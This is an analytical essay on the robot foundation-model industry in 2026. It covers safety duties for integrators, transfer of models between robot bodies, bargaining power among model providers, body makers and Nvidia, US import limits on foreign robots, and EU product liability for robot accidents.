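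The accident that killed Holbrook also had more to do with the design of the zones than with how the arms moved. A better model might have recognised a person in the zone, but somebody would still have had to consider that a technician might take a short cut.

A robot foundation model makes this work harder. A conventional program repeats the same path, so the integrator can watch every movement before it signs the declaration. A model may move the arm differently each time, and its provider may replace it later. A careful integrator therefore assumes that the arm could go anywhere within its reach at the highest speed the safety controller allows. It then has to install larger fences or set lower speeds, which removes some of the benefit of a flexible robot. To safely use smaller fences or higher speeds, a small firm needs test results from the model provider and notice of every update,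 but it has little power to demand either.

Integrators will therefore probably lose the simple jobs and keep those with dangerous tools, heavy loads or many machines. Their safety duties in the simple jobs will pass to someone else. A body maker that sells a finished machine for one purpose can plan for those duties, but a warehouse that buys an arm, fine-tunes a model on its own recordings and puts the robot to work may not realise that in Europe it has become the machine's manufacturer.

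Model providers would presumably like to sell a general component and leave each application to someone else, as Fanuc does. But Fanuc can argue that its arms go exactly where the integrator's program sends them, and a model provider can't argue this as easily because its product determines the movements.

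## How easily can a robot brain be moved to another body?

Factories that own hundreds of arms from one brand tend to buy that brand again, because their programs run only on that brand's arms. A robot foundation model could weaken this tie if it moves easily between bodies, because the bodies would then be interchangeable. Models would likewise be interchangeable if a body accepted any of them.

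The bargaining formula shows how much the cost of moving matters. Suppose again that a robot earns a joint profit of $20,000 a year, that only one model can do the job, and that rival body makers with equally good machines would accept almost none of the profit. If fitting the model to a rival body costs $2,000 per robot for each year of service, the model provider could keep $18,000 by switching, so it gets $19,000. If the fitting costs $16,000, it could keep only $4,000 by switching, so its share falls to $12,000 and the body maker's rises from $1,000 to $8,000, although the body maker's robot is no better.

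### How one model drives different machines

A model that drives many robots needs a common format for its inputs and outputs. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin et al., 2026) describes the format that Physical Intelligence uses. The model takes joint readings and up to four camera views, from the front, the rear and each wrist, and the rear view is optional. A label in the prompt sets whether the model outputs joint angles or hand positions. Hand positions brought no clear advantage in tests of the company's earlier models, although they ought to be easier to move between robots, since they mean the same on a long arm as on a short one and ordinary software can work out the joint angles.

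Hands are harder to standardise. The model in *EgoScale* (2026) uses one format for wrist movements on every robot and adds a small translating network for each type of hand. It represents the human hands it learned from with 22 separate joint movements, which a translator converts into the seven available to a three-fingered robot hand. Skild AI's *Building the general-purpose robotic brain* (2025) instead describes a model with a slow part that chooses the movements and a fast part that turns them into joint angles and motor torques. A model provider that supplies both parts takes over some of the low-level control that normally belongs to the body maker.

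The model then needs recordings from many machines. Open X-Embodiment, a collaboration between research laboratories, pooled them in 2023, and a year later Physical Intelligence added its own data from eight robots to train π0. The company has since added recordings from Weave, which makes a laundry robot, to the general training of a later model. But most of the available data comes from a few popular arms and grippers, according to *UniLatent* (2026). Models therefore better suit the bodies that already sell well, which helps those bodies sell.

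*MotorMind* (2026) notes that fine-tuning is the usual remedy for a machine outside this group. Parada gives the most optimistic published figure, typically fewer than 200 examples for a new two-armed robot, but also calls transferring skills between bodies "incredibly difficult".

### New tasks and new bodies

Skild AI's S1, released in August 2026, watches one video of a task and then carries it out without further training. Skild AI's *Introducing S1* compares it with a model that is given written instructions instead of a video. Both models had the same design except for the part that reads the prompt, and both learned from the same 100,000 hours of data. On tasks from the training data, S1 succeeded 96 percent of the time and the other model 89 percent, according to eesel AI's *Skild AI S1*. On unseen tasks, S1 succeeded 66 percent of the time and the other model 9 percent.

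These are success rates for single steps on Skild's own tests, and a person corrected each failure so the robot could attempt the next step. If steps fail independently and nobody helps, a robot that succeeds at 66 percent of steps will finish a ten-step task less than 2 percent of the time, and one that succeeds at 96 percent will finish about two-thirds of the time. Even so, the other model needed about 380 training examples of the unseen tasks to match S1's result from one video, and it reached 86 percent with 2,000 examples.

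S1's results cover only new tasks. The video can show a human hand or a different robot, but Skild reports no score for S1 controlling a robot it wasn't trained on. Skild says an earlier walking model could adapt to an unfamiliar body, but walking involves no grasping, so this is weak evidence about a warehouse arm.

Physical Intelligence taught its model π0.7 to fold shirts mainly with a small, light two-armed robot. It then had the model fold shirts with two UR5e industrial arms, which are much longer and heavier and for which the company had no folding data. The model succeeded in 80 percent of its attempts. Ten of the company's most experienced operators succeeded in 80.6 percent of theirs, working the same arms by remote control. They too had folded shirts with the small robot but never with these arms, and each had three attempts without practice.

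Operators of the small robot often tilt the gripper to press the cloth against the table. On the larger arms, π0.7 instead gripped the cloth from straight above, which suits those arms better. A second model helped by generating pictures of what the next stage should look like.

π0.7 had already been trained on recordings of the arms doing other jobs, though Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), the company's shorter account, places them among the machines with the least training data. Ai and colleagues report success rates of 60 to 80 percent for unseen tasks or unseen pairings of task and robot, and often more than 90 percent for familiar ones. Even with these limits, a model provider that has some data from a body may be able to give it skills learned on a cheaper one, which would make the body maker's own recordings of a task less valuable in bargaining.

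Google DeepMind tested Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 on two robots that it had left out of the model's general training and introduced only during later training: the low-cost SO101 and a machine from Dexmate. As the hours of data for each task increased, the success rate rose from 6.7 to 53.3 percent on the SO101 and from 24.4 to 75.6 percent on the Dexmate. The previous version of the model reached only 6.7 and 33.3 percent, respectively. A warehouse can't use a robot that fails about a quarter of the time, but this is a large improvement for one generation.

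Other researchers' results are similar. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) reports that a model fine-tuned for a simulated humanoid absent from its earlier training succeeded 54 percent of the time, and 51 percent with half the data. More of the same recordings would evidently not have raised the success rate quickly. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) compares four models after fine-tuning on the real arm and identifies unstable movement as the main cause of failure.

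Without fine-tuning, a model moved to a new robot may reach for the right object and still fail at the task. *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026) reports a trial of π0.5, an earlier Physical Intelligence model, on another laboratory's robot. The robot reached for the correct object 70 to 80 percent of the time but never picked one up. The researchers suspected that differences in the gripper and the position of the overhead camera caused the failures.

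### Changing the arm or changing the gripper

The best independent comparison, *Robot-to-Robot Transfer of Public VLA Checkpoints* (Hwang, Seo and Won, 2026), supports that suspicion. It tested five publicly available models in simulation without fine-tuning, giving each model 120 attempts on each combination of hardware. On the original arm and gripper, the models succeeded 96 to 116 times. With a UR5e arm and the original gripper, the four models that use a wrist camera still succeeded 88 to 106 times. The fifth, which has only an external view, fell from 96 successes to 37.

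The researchers then kept the arm but fitted it with one of three industrial grippers. No model succeeded more than 30 times with any of these grippers, and in most cases the count was 15 or fewer.

Simulation made it possible to separate the effects of the gripper's appearance from those of its physical properties. Two of the models, including π0.5, failed mainly because the new gripper looked different in the wrist camera's image. For two others, the new shape, length and grip caused more trouble than the new look. Different fixes therefore worked in different cases. Painting the old gripper into the image raised one model from 0 to 75 successes in 100, while moving the camera and adjusting the gripper's settings left it at 0. With another model and gripper, those adjustments worked much better than the painting.

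Hiding the hand from the model altogether can also work. In *Cloak* (2026), a version of π0.5 scored 89.3 for task progress with the original gripper but 54.4 with a robot hand from Sharpa. A model whose camera images never showed the hand scored 81.8 with the same hand.

If these results hold on real machines, an arm does little to protect its maker from being replaced, and an unusual hand does more. A model provider could remove much of that protection by requiring every body maker to fit the same gripper and wrist camera. The body makers would then compete mainly on price and reliability, much as Android phone makers do.

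### The Model Hardware Standard

A shared interface could also make robot bodies easier to swap. In August 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, opened a trial of such an interface, the Model Hardware Standard, to a group of laboratories and manufacturers. The standard covers robot arms as well as microscopes and other laboratory instruments.

The standard is built around a driver, a program that translates between a computer and a device. Every driver uses the same simple commands. A read command gets a value, such as the current temperature, and a write command sets one. Users can add facts that the code doesn't contain, such as the weight of a robot arm, by typing them in ordinary language or answering an AI agent's questions. The driver then generates a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what a model can adjust and which safety limits apply. An agent that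 reads the file can operate a device it has never used before. A wrong limit in the file could mislead every model that relies on it, so somebody has to be responsible for the file's accuracy.

Anthropic reports that with its standard, connecting equipment takes hours or minutes instead of weeks or months. Doosan Robotics is testing the standard on its arms, including for coordinating several robots. Universal Robots has had early access and plans to support it. Any company's model can use the standard, and Anthropic intends to make it open source.

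The standard makes it easier to connect and supervise a robot, but it doesn't give a model the skill to grasp objects. A file can list how wide a gripper opens, and the model may still drop the crate. When a device has to move faster than the agent can reason, the agent writes a program in advance for the device to run. Anthropic also warns that Claude's understanding of space and physics still requires expert oversight. *Embodied Agents Take Control* (2026) shows the problem in a test of a different but similarly simple interface, through which a general AI model steered a real robot one step at a time. At doorways, the camera could get past the frame before the body did, and the interface didn't check whether the robot had made the movement the model asked for.

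Customers should gain most from such a standard, because they can threaten to replace either supplier. Of the two suppliers, the one with fewer good rivals benefits more. If three models are equally capable and only one body is strong enough for the crates, easy connections let that body's maker force the model makers to compete with each other. Anthropic sells models but not robots, so it benefits if devices become cheaper and easier to exchange, but its competitors can use the same drivers.

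Established arm makers have more to lose, since their own programming languages keep many customers from switching. The announcement names none of the four largest. Doosan and Universal Robots have fewer existing customers to protect and could win some from the leaders.

### What does not move with the model

The π0.7 model receives images and joint readings but no touch or force measurements, which Google's on-device model also lacks. A body maker that fits expensive touch sensors will get little from them until a model provider trains on their data. Hands with many joints are difficult even for models trained on them. eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2* gives figures from Google's own chart of 89.6 percent for precise insertion with a two-fingered gripper and 40 percent for a ziplock bag with a five-fingered hand. The tasks differ, so only part of that gap is due to the hand.

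Reaction time also depends on the body. Physical Intelligence's own robots take 50 commands a second, and the UR5e arms take 20. The company's system executes up to 25 actions before it starts a new batch, which is half a second of movement on the faster robots but 1.25 seconds on the UR5e. The same model can therefore react much later to a person's hand on one machine than on another. The model ran on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre processor that few robots carry, and a slower computer would add to the delay.

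Even two robots of the same type start to move differently as they wear. Hwang and colleagues halved the controller gain, which makes an arm respond more weakly, though they did not test worn machines. With the gain halved, π0.5's successes fell from 108 to 23 when it executed all 50 actions in a chunk, but it succeeded 109 times when it executed only ten. Short chunks helped much less when the researchers turned the base of the arm by 15 or 30 degrees, which is more than a careless installer might turn it. Six test movements were enough to measure that error and correct for nearly all of it.

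Safety approval also doesn't transfer to a new body. Google DeepMind evaluated its model's safety on specific bodies, and those results are weak evidence of its safety on a heavier arm. Stopping time also differs between arms, so the integrator has to recalculate the distance to every light curtain even if the model is unchanged.

### The cost of switching the warehouse robot

Companies publish how much data a switch takes, but nobody appears to have published the full cost of one. The figures below are a rough estimate of the cost of moving the crate robot's model to a different body, assuming that an hour of a technician's and a robot's time costs $100.

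| Work | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Recording demonstrations | $700 | $20,000 |
| Computing | $300 | $3,000 |
| Testing in the warehouse | $5,000 | $15,000 |
| New risk assessment | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Total | $16,000 | $58,000 |

The low figure for recording assumes 200 demonstrations, the number Parada suggests, at two minutes each. Generalist AI, another model provider, claims to need even less, about an hour of robot data for a new task, according to Robotics and Automation News (2026). The high figure assumes 100 hours of usable recordings and another 100 hours for resets and mistakes. Skild AI, which has an interest in making the usual method look expensive, says a reliable robot needs tens to hundreds of hours.

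*Any2Any* (2026) gives the closest measurement of the computing needed. Moving a motion controller from one humanoid to another took four processors about 22.5 hours, which costs $270 at $3 per processor-hour. The high estimate allows for ten attempts.

Testing costs more than the recordings if the model learns quickly. To be 95 percent confident that the robot drops fewer than one crate in 1,000, the integrator has to move about 3,000 crates without a drop, which takes 50 hours at one crate a minute. The high estimate covers three rounds of testing, because a failed test means training the model further and repeating the test from the beginning. Published scores can't replace this testing. Hwang and colleagues found that two undocumented test settings together changed one model's success rate by 20 percentage points. The cost of the risk assessment is an assumption and would vary with the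 site.

Most of this work is done once for each type of robot and workplace, so the cost per robot falls as the fleet grows. For a single robot, $16,000 is most of a year's joint profit and $58,000 is almost three years' worth. Spread over 50 identical robots in similar aisles, the cost is $320 to $1,160 each. A large warehouse company can therefore credibly threaten to switch, but a small one probably can't.

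The estimate leaves out the price of the new bodies. Replacing the model requires similar training and tests, but the warehouse can keep the robots it already owns, provided the body maker allows other models to run on them. A model provider therefore faces competition throughout a robot's life, while a body maker faces it mainly when the customer is about to buy.

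## Who has the stronger hand in the robot market in 2026?

In 2026, few companies in the new robot market had published a profit, so there was little known profit for suppliers to divide. Unitree, a Chinese body maker, earned a profit even though its spending on AI rose sharply. The two best-known independent model providers have raised billions of dollars from investors, but one has no revenue yet and the other has published its sales without its costs.

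### Companies that sell the brain

Physical Intelligence opened its newest models to outside developers on 13 October 2026. Two weeks later it was in talks to raise at least $1 billion at a valuation of about $20 billion, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026). Investors had valued it at $11.5 billion earlier in the year. Bloomberg's sources said it had no revenue, although robots in a laundromat and in warehouses already use its models.

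Skild AI is further ahead commercially. It had revenue of about $30 million in 2025, and by September 2026 it reported a run rate of $100 million, which is what its recurring sales would total over a year at the same pace. Popa reports that the company grew from eight customers to more than 60 during 2026.

Licence fees alone can hardly explain this revenue. Skild's software runs on hundreds of robots. Even at 900 robots, the run rate is about $111,000 per robot, more than three times the average price of a factory arm. The total probably includes engineering work, hardware or robots that Skild has yet to install. In April 2026 Skild bought Zebra Technologies' robotics division, along with its installed machines and existing customers, according to TMTPost's Chinese commentary *OpenAI 曾说只做大脑，如今招了 27 个制造身体的员工*. So Skild may earn part of its revenue as an integrator.

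Skild's newest model, S1, can't have contributed much, because the company expects to install it for customers only in 2027 (Crow, 2026, *Skild AI plans real-world deployment of its S1 general-purpose robot brain*). At an Nvidia factory in Houston, S1 reached 98.9 percent accuracy with three hours of data, while the previous model needed three days to reach 95 percent.

Skild also needs other companies' sales channels. In March Skild AI (2026) announced that it was working with ABB, Universal Robots and the mobile-robot maker MiR to build its model into their machines. It gave no prices or volumes and did not mention exclusivity. Universal Robots also has early access to Anthropic's hardware standard, so it still has alternatives to Skild. SoftBank, which has agreed to buy ABB's robot business, led Skild's $1.4 billion funding round in January. If the purchase goes ahead outside China, SoftBank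 will have money in both Skild and the ABB business that Skild is working with.

### Nvidia and Google

Skild trains its model in Nvidia's simulators, produces extra training data with Nvidia's Cosmos models and runs the result on Nvidia's Jetson computers. Nvidia has invested in Skild and is also a customer. But it also publishes its own robot models, called GR00T, which anyone can download instead of paying Skild.

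Nvidia earns very little from the computers inside humanoids. Live in the Future's *NVIDIA Sells a $2,999 Robot Brain to Every Major Humanoid Maker Except One* gives $2,999 as the price of a Jetson Thor module in orders of at least 1,000. Analysts expected companies to ship 50,000 to 100,000 humanoids in 2026. If every one contained a Thor, Nvidia would take in at most $300 million, about a quarter of one percent of the $115.8 billion in revenue that Xinhua reported for Nvidia's latest quarter. Losing any one of these customers would barely affect Nvidia's revenue, but a robot maker that left Nvidia would have to rework its software for another chip.

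The larger sum may come from training. The same blog estimates that humanoid makers need $875 million to $1.75 billion of computing a year, most of it on Nvidia's chips. It assumes that ten companies each train 50 separate skills 1,000 times a year. The estimate is a guess, and it could be much too high if one foundation model can learn many skills at once.

In June 2026 Nvidia presented a reference humanoid, a ready-made design for researchers. It combines a Unitree H2 Plus body, two five-fingered hands from Sharpa and Nvidia's Jetson Thor computer. Unitree is to sell the complete robot for an estimated $95,000, and Stanford and ETH Zurich are among the first partners. If laboratories develop their methods on this machine, more of their software will suit Nvidia's chips. Unitree gains sales, but Nvidia could more easily choose a different body for the next version than Unitree could find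 one other supplier of chips, simulators and models.

Google DeepMind also relies on robot bodies made by other companies. It announced partnerships with the humanoid maker Apptronik in March 2025 and with Boston Dynamics in January 2026. Because Google has other sources of income, it can wait longer for a good deal than an independent model provider that needs revenue.

### Companies that want both layers

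In February 2024, OpenAI joined a $675 million funding round for Figure, an American humanoid robot maker, and agreed to develop models for its robots. Figure ended the agreement a year later. Figure's founder, Brett Adcock, argued that the company could not outsource its AI, just as it could not outsource its hardware, according to TMTPost. In March 2026 he added that OpenAI had been unable to give the hardware the daily and weekly attention it needed.

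Adcock has a stake in this explanation because Figure now promotes its own model, Helix. But his complaint is what Christensen's theory predicts for a product that isn't yet good enough.

Figure's patents suggest that it takes the body just as seriously. Evidence Engineering's *Humanoid Robots in 2026* describes a design with 42 actuators in only seven sizes, which lets Figure share tools and buy parts in bulk. Figure has also patented gearboxes of a different type from those a few specialists supply, but it still buys its computers from Nvidia.

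Tesla also makes its own chips. It plans to build a million humanoids a year on a converted car assembly line in California, but it shipped only 150 in 2025. Live in the Future estimates that designing a chip costs less than buying Nvidia's only once a company makes 300,000 to 500,000 robots a year. Tesla's threshold may be lower because its robot chip was developed from the one in its cars.

OpenAI is also moving toward making both brain and body, starting from the brain. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told *Fortune* that the details of a robot's design mattered less than its brain. Yet in October 2026 the company was advertising 27 robotics jobs, four of them for actuator specialists. The Cornell engineer Guy Hoffman read all the advertisements and concluded that OpenAI was assembling a team to design its own robot, though none of the advertisements mentions a production target or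 a price. TMTPost suggests that OpenAI mainly wants the robots to collect training data, which would explain why it cares about the quality of its motors before it has anything to sell.

1X, a humanoid maker that OpenAI's investment fund backed in 2023, may therefore soon face competition from the company that supplied a model for its robot.

### Chinese body makers

Unitree lists its G1 humanoid at $16,000 and the smaller R1 at $5,900. Its founder, Wang Xingxing, said in October that the company makes tens of thousands of robots a year, along with several hundred thousand joint motors and modules. Unitree probably keeps its prices low largely by making its own joints. Evidence Engineering puts the current cost of a humanoid joint at $500 to $2,000, so 20 to 30 joints would cost $10,000 to $60,000, which could easily exceed the price of a whole G1.

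Unitree's revenue rose 56 percent to $273 million in the first nine months of 2026, according to Chen (2026) in *Unitree Robotics posts 56% revenue growth in first nine months of 2026*. In the third quarter, its revenue grew 70 percent from a year earlier, but its net profit fell 17 percent to 113 million yuan (about $17 million), according to 胡 (2026) in *增收不增利，宇树科技第三季度净利润环比下降49.55%*. Unitree therefore kept about 17 yuan of every 100 in third-quarter revenue as net profit, compared with 35 a year earlier.

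Part of the reason is that some models have become cheaper. AgiBot, another Chinese company, shipped more humanoids than Unitree in the first half of the year. 凤凰网 calculates in *宇树上市首份季报* (2026) that Unitree's quarterly gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, fell from 58 to 51 percent.

The other part is the brain, which Unitree is trying to build itself. It spent 127 million yuan on research in the quarter, three and a half times as much as a year earlier, and attributed the increase chiefly to AI models and computing for them. Of the 4.2 billion yuan of projects in its share sale, it planned to spend 2.02 billion on models. It also works with outside model companies, so it is preparing a second source while it develops its own models.

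A gross margin of 51 percent is high for a manufacturer, but it is weak evidence that Unitree has power over model providers. Its robots mostly perform at commercial events or serve researchers, and have not entered factories on a large scale, according to Caixin's *宇树发布上市后首份财报 营收增速放缓、利润下降* (2026). A robot hardly needs a foundation model to dance on a stage. Bargaining between robot makers and model providers will matter more when customers buy humanoids for ordinary work.

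Other Chinese companies are increasing production. UBTech shipped 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025, 22 times as many as the year before. Leju Robotics and Dongfang Precision run a factory in Foshan that assembles a humanoid every half hour, with a target of 10,000 a year. If such factories run at capacity, buyers will have more bodies to choose from, and makers will find it harder to charge a premium.

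Robot makers all need similar parts. According to Evidence Engineering, Japan produces 60 percent of harmonic drives, a compact type of precision gearbox, and China produces 19 percent. A new gearbox plant takes two to three years to reach production. Chinese gearboxes cost about 30 percent less than imported ones but do not yet last as long in heavy industrial use.

Magnets are a harder problem for companies outside China. Elon Musk acknowledged in 2025 that China's export controls on rare-earth magnets were limiting production of Tesla's humanoid. China later suspended the controls until 10 November 2026, so robot makers had to plan around a deadline in a trade dispute. The big humanoid makers all use these magnets, and none has patented an actuator that works without them, though patents aren't a complete record, since Tesla may rely on its suppliers or keep its work secret. Even a company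 that owns both brain and body can depend on a part that it can't make itself or buy outside China.

### American limits on foreign robots

American customers can't simply choose the cheapest body. On 28 July 2026 the US communications regulator, the FCC (2026), added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its list of equipment that threatens national security. It did so because government security agencies had found that attackers could take control of such robots remotely or use them to spy on Americans. New models on the list can't get the authorisation companies need before importing or selling most electronic devices.

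The rule applies to robots that move on the ground, weigh more than 4.4 pounds and have sensors, a network connection and software for moving or perceiving, whether that software runs on the robot or elsewhere. Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026) explains that fixed industrial arms are exempt. The crate robot would be exempt if the integrator bolted it beside the conveyor, but not if it drove along the aisle. Among Skild's partners, Universal Robots makes arms, while MiR would need an exemption for any new models it doesn't build in the United States.

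Whatever its manufacturer's nationality, a robot counts as foreign unless it is made in the United States and American parts account for more than 65 percent of the cost of its components. The threshold rises to 75 percent in 2029, according to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*. By McKinsey's figures, actuators make up at least 40 percent of the cost of a humanoid's parts, so a humanoid with foreign actuators would reach at most 60 percent, even if all its other parts were American. The government generally waives the parts test for goods already sold off the shelf, but that may not help a new model.

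Unitree can keep selling its existing models in the United States. Its G1, H2 and R1 humanoids are already authorised there, and the country brought in only 13.3 percent of its revenue in the latest period covered by its prospectus, according to *China’s Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions* (Ma, 2026), an article in a Chinese state-run newspaper. Unitree warns in the prospectus that its next generation of robots may be kept out of the US market. The prospectus lists the H2 as authorised but not the H2 Plus, the body in Nvidia's reference humanoid. American universities may therefore be unable to buy Nvidia's design unless Unitree obtained authorisation for the H2 Plus in time.

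The rule may also affect the robot's brain. Makers of older foreign robots can update them until at least January 2029 if the updates prevent harm or keep the robots working. It is unclear whether a new foundation model that gives a robot extra skills would qualify. A robot body is worth less to a model provider if customers can buy it legally but can't freely improve it.

Companies can apply to the Department of War for an exemption until January 2028, but they must disclose their suppliers and present a plan to manufacture in the United States. Morrison Foerster considers approval highly unlikely for robots that depend heavily on Chinese parts. Ma notes that Reuters' sources expected many suppliers from other countries to receive exemptions. But ETNews's *새우등 터진 韓 로봇, 美 수출 제동* (2026) reported in September that some South Korean robot makers could no longer export to the United States. Intel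 obtained a one-year waiver in October to avoid disrupting its chip manufacturing, according to Reuters' *FCC grants Intel waiver for foreign-made robotic devices* (2026).

The rule does not restrict purchases by the federal government (FCC fact sheet), but other measures might. In June the Pentagon put Unitree on its list of Chinese companies with military links (Stan, 2026, *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree to its Chinese military companies list*). In July the House of Representatives passed a bill to bar the military from using Chinese robots (Chen, 2026, *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies*). The Commerce Department had also opened an inquiry into robot imports in September 2025, which could lead to tariffs (Thompson Hine, *Robotics and Industrial Machinery*).

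American body makers gain from these limits, partly at the expense of American model providers. In the earlier example with one suitable model and many near-identical bodies, the model provider received $19,500 of a $20,000 joint profit. Suppose the limits leave only two bodies. The better one costs more than the earlier bodies, so the joint profit falls to $16,000, and the other would allow only $10,000. The model provider now gets $13,000, and the body maker gets $3,000 instead of $500 without having improved its robot.

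### Free models and new competitors

Free models put pressure on model providers by limiting what they can charge. Suppose a robot earns a joint profit of $14,000 a year with a free model and $20,000 with the best paid one. No body maker would pay more than the $6,000 difference for the paid model. If the free model improves enough to raise the profit to $18,000, that limit falls to $2,000, even though the paid model is as good as before.

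Physical Intelligence faces competition from its own earlier open model, π0.5. In December 2026, Multiverse Computing released versions of π0.5 that are 60 percent smaller. They run on a small Nvidia computer that didn't have enough memory for the original, according to *Robotics & physical AI*, a news digest from AIAIAI.FYI. One of them scored 30.8 percent on a public benchmark, compared with 20.5 percent for the original. A warehouse couldn't use either, so free alternatives do not yet limit prices much for demanding work.

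The same digest cites a *Financial Times* report that DeepSeek and Moonshot, two Chinese AI developers, are now working on robot models. Both have published open weights for their language models. If they do the same with their robot models, Chinese body makers will have good alternatives to licensing an American model, and Unitree will have less need for the model it is paying to develop.

### Who owns the recordings?

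A paid model can stay ahead if customers' robots keep improving it. Skild's president, Abhinav Gupta, argued that "whoever has the deployment advantage will also get the data advantage" in The Next Web's *The “GPT moment” for robots is already here* (2026). Five hundred robots working ten hours a day would record 100,000 hours in 20 days, as much as S1 learned from. Much of this would repeat the same few movements, so the rare failures probably matter more than their share of the hours.

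Skild AI says its model improves by combining data from different customers' robots. But no large model provider or body maker appears to have published terms that settle who owns recordings from working robots, or whether a customer can keep them out of a shared model. Physical Intelligence has already used Weave's recordings in general training. A warehouse whose contract doesn't cover this should probably assume its recordings will help improve a model that its competitors can also license.

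It matters who can use the recordings as well as who owns them. A contract could let the warehouse own the recordings and still let the model provider train on them forever. It could also allow the training but require the provider to hand over a usable copy.

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives customers some control over the data their robots generate. The user of a connected product can access its data and share it with another company, though not for developing a competing product. A company that holds non-personal data from the product needs a contract with the user before it can use that data. The Act may not cover everything a model provider derives from the recordings, such as labels or the trained model, which account for much of the value.

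A rich company can also pay for data instead of relying on customers' robots to collect it. Since February 2025, OpenAI has run a site in San Francisco where contractors guide robot arms through household tasks around the clock. It began with about 100 people and now has more than four times as many. If paid demonstrations work well enough, a large fleet of customers' robots will be less of an advantage than Gupta expects.

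### Four possible winners

Investors seem to expect large profits at several layers. Unitree sold shares at 150.80 yuan in August, and they later reached 1,100 yuan before falling to 666 yuan on 29 October, according to Yicai Global's *Unitree Drops as Profit Shrinks 17%, R&D Expenses Surge 250%*. At that price, the company was worth about $40 billion, more than Physical Intelligence and Skild combined.

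| Company | Sales | Robots | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical Intelligence | None yet | Builds none for sale | About $20 billion, in talks |
| Skild AI | $100 million a year at the September rate | Hundreds running its model | $14 billion in January |
| Unitree | $273 million in nine months | Tens of thousands made a year | About $40 billion in late October |

Valuations reflect investors' expectations rather than profit. Unitree was valued at more than 500 times its annualized 2026 profit, and Skild at 140 times its annual sales. These valuations can't show which layer will win, especially since Unitree's investors are also paying for a future brain.

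The model provider's best argument is that robot bodies are getting cheaper and more alike, while one good model can work in many of them. Unitree's spending supports this, because a successful body maker would not put almost half of its planned investment into models if it thought they would soon be a commodity. The most serious evidence against the argument is Figure's departure from OpenAI. Figure had access to one of the world's leading AI developers and still preferred to build its own model. Each large body maker that does the same leaves model providers with one fewer customer and may start competing with them.

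Body makers are making profits, and they can sell robots before the robots are clever enough for most work. American rules also protect some of them from the cheapest competition. But Unitree lost its lead in humanoid shipments within half a year, and its profit fell while its sales grew quickly. Enchanted Tools, a French robot maker, entered liquidation in December 2026, less than six months after it presented a new robot. A body maker with many rivals can sell a lot of robots without gaining much power over its suppliers.

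Nvidia probably has the strongest position today. It sells to most of the competitors and doesn't depend on any one of them. It also has a free model that it can use to keep other companies' licence fees down. However, Evidence Engineering estimates that chips account for only 5 to 10 percent of a humanoid's parts cost, and smaller models can run on much cheaper chips. Tesla shows that a company with enough volume can design its own chips. Nvidia therefore has the most power over robot makers while they are small and have little profit for it to take.

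A company that makes both the robot's brain and its body doesn't have to split its profit with another supplier or negotiate every change to the interface. This advantage should matter most while robots are unreliable, as they still are. But the company must also fund two difficult research programmes before either earns anything. Tesla, which makes both, shipped only 150 robots in 2025, while UBTech shipped seven times as many full-size humanoids.

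## Who must pay when a licensed robot brain injures someone?

A company that makes both a robot's brain and its body has few other suppliers to blame when the robot hurts someone. In the crate accident, the injured worker can't tell which of three suppliers was at fault. Under European, American and Chinese law, the company that supplied the finished robot is usually the easiest to sue. The laws differ more on whether the model provider must also pay, and on how much the worker must find out about the model.

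### What the new European rules cover

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 rules on strict product liability. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026, a start date that the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) made one day earlier in May. Products sold before then, including nearly every robot now at work in Europe, stay under the old rules. Suppose the crate robot starts work in a German warehouse in January 2027 and drops the crate in June.

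Under strict liability, the worker must prove a defect and the harm it caused, but not that anyone was careless. A robot is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public is entitled to expect, even if it carries a warning label. Courts must consider foreseeable misuse, including lapses of concentration, so the worker may win even if they walked too close to the shelf.

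Only people can claim under the directive, so it gives the warehouse company nothing for the goods in the crate. The worker can recover medical costs and lost income, plus compensation for pain if national law provides for it. A contract can't take away the worker's claim, and member states may not cap it.

The 1985 rules did not mention software, and lawyers argued for years about whether it was a product. Under the new directive, it is one, whether it runs on the robot or on a distant server, and a company that provides an AI system counts as a manufacturer. But information is not a product, and neither is source code on its own, so a provider that publishes only a file of trained parameters might argue that it has supplied information. This argument looks weak, because the directive covers digital files that control machines automatically, such as a design for a 3D printer.

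### Which companies the worker can sue

A body maker that sells a finished robot with a licensed model inside is liable for the whole robot, including the model. If the model made the robot defective, the model provider is also liable. A victim with €100,000 of losses can then collect the full amount from either company, and whichever one pays can try to recover money from the other.

In the crate accident, the integrator is the manufacturer because it assembled and delivered the robot. The body maker supplied a body without a brain, so it should be liable only for defects in the body. If the warehouse company had assembled the robot for its own use, it would be the manufacturer.

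A body maker can become responsible for someone else's model by agreeing to its installation or presenting it as part of the robot. Under European Union rules, it does not become responsible merely by making installation technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to forbid them. A cautious body maker therefore has a reason to publish an open interface and let its customers choose the model. ABB, Universal Robots and MiR plan to build Skild AI's model into their robots, so in Europe they would be liable for Skild's mistakes as well as their own.

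The worker's options depend on why the crate fell. If the new version of the model made the gripper hold the crate too loosely, the model was a defective component, and both the model provider and the integrator are liable. If the gripper left the factory with a faulty sensor, the body maker and the integrator are liable.

Liability is harder to judge if the integrator recorded only light crates. A component's maker is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the finished product's design or from instructions given by that product's manufacturer. The model provider would argue that its model was sound until the integrator trained it on only light crates. But the provider later carried that training over to a new version without testing it in the warehouse, so it would struggle to blame the integrator alone.

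If the warehouse overfilled the crate, the robot may not be defective, and the worker would then have no product claim. But people often overfill crates, and a court could expect a robot to detect an excessive load and not lift it. If the robot was defective and the warehouse was also at fault, the manufacturers still owe the worker full compensation. In practice, only the worker's negligence can reduce that amount.

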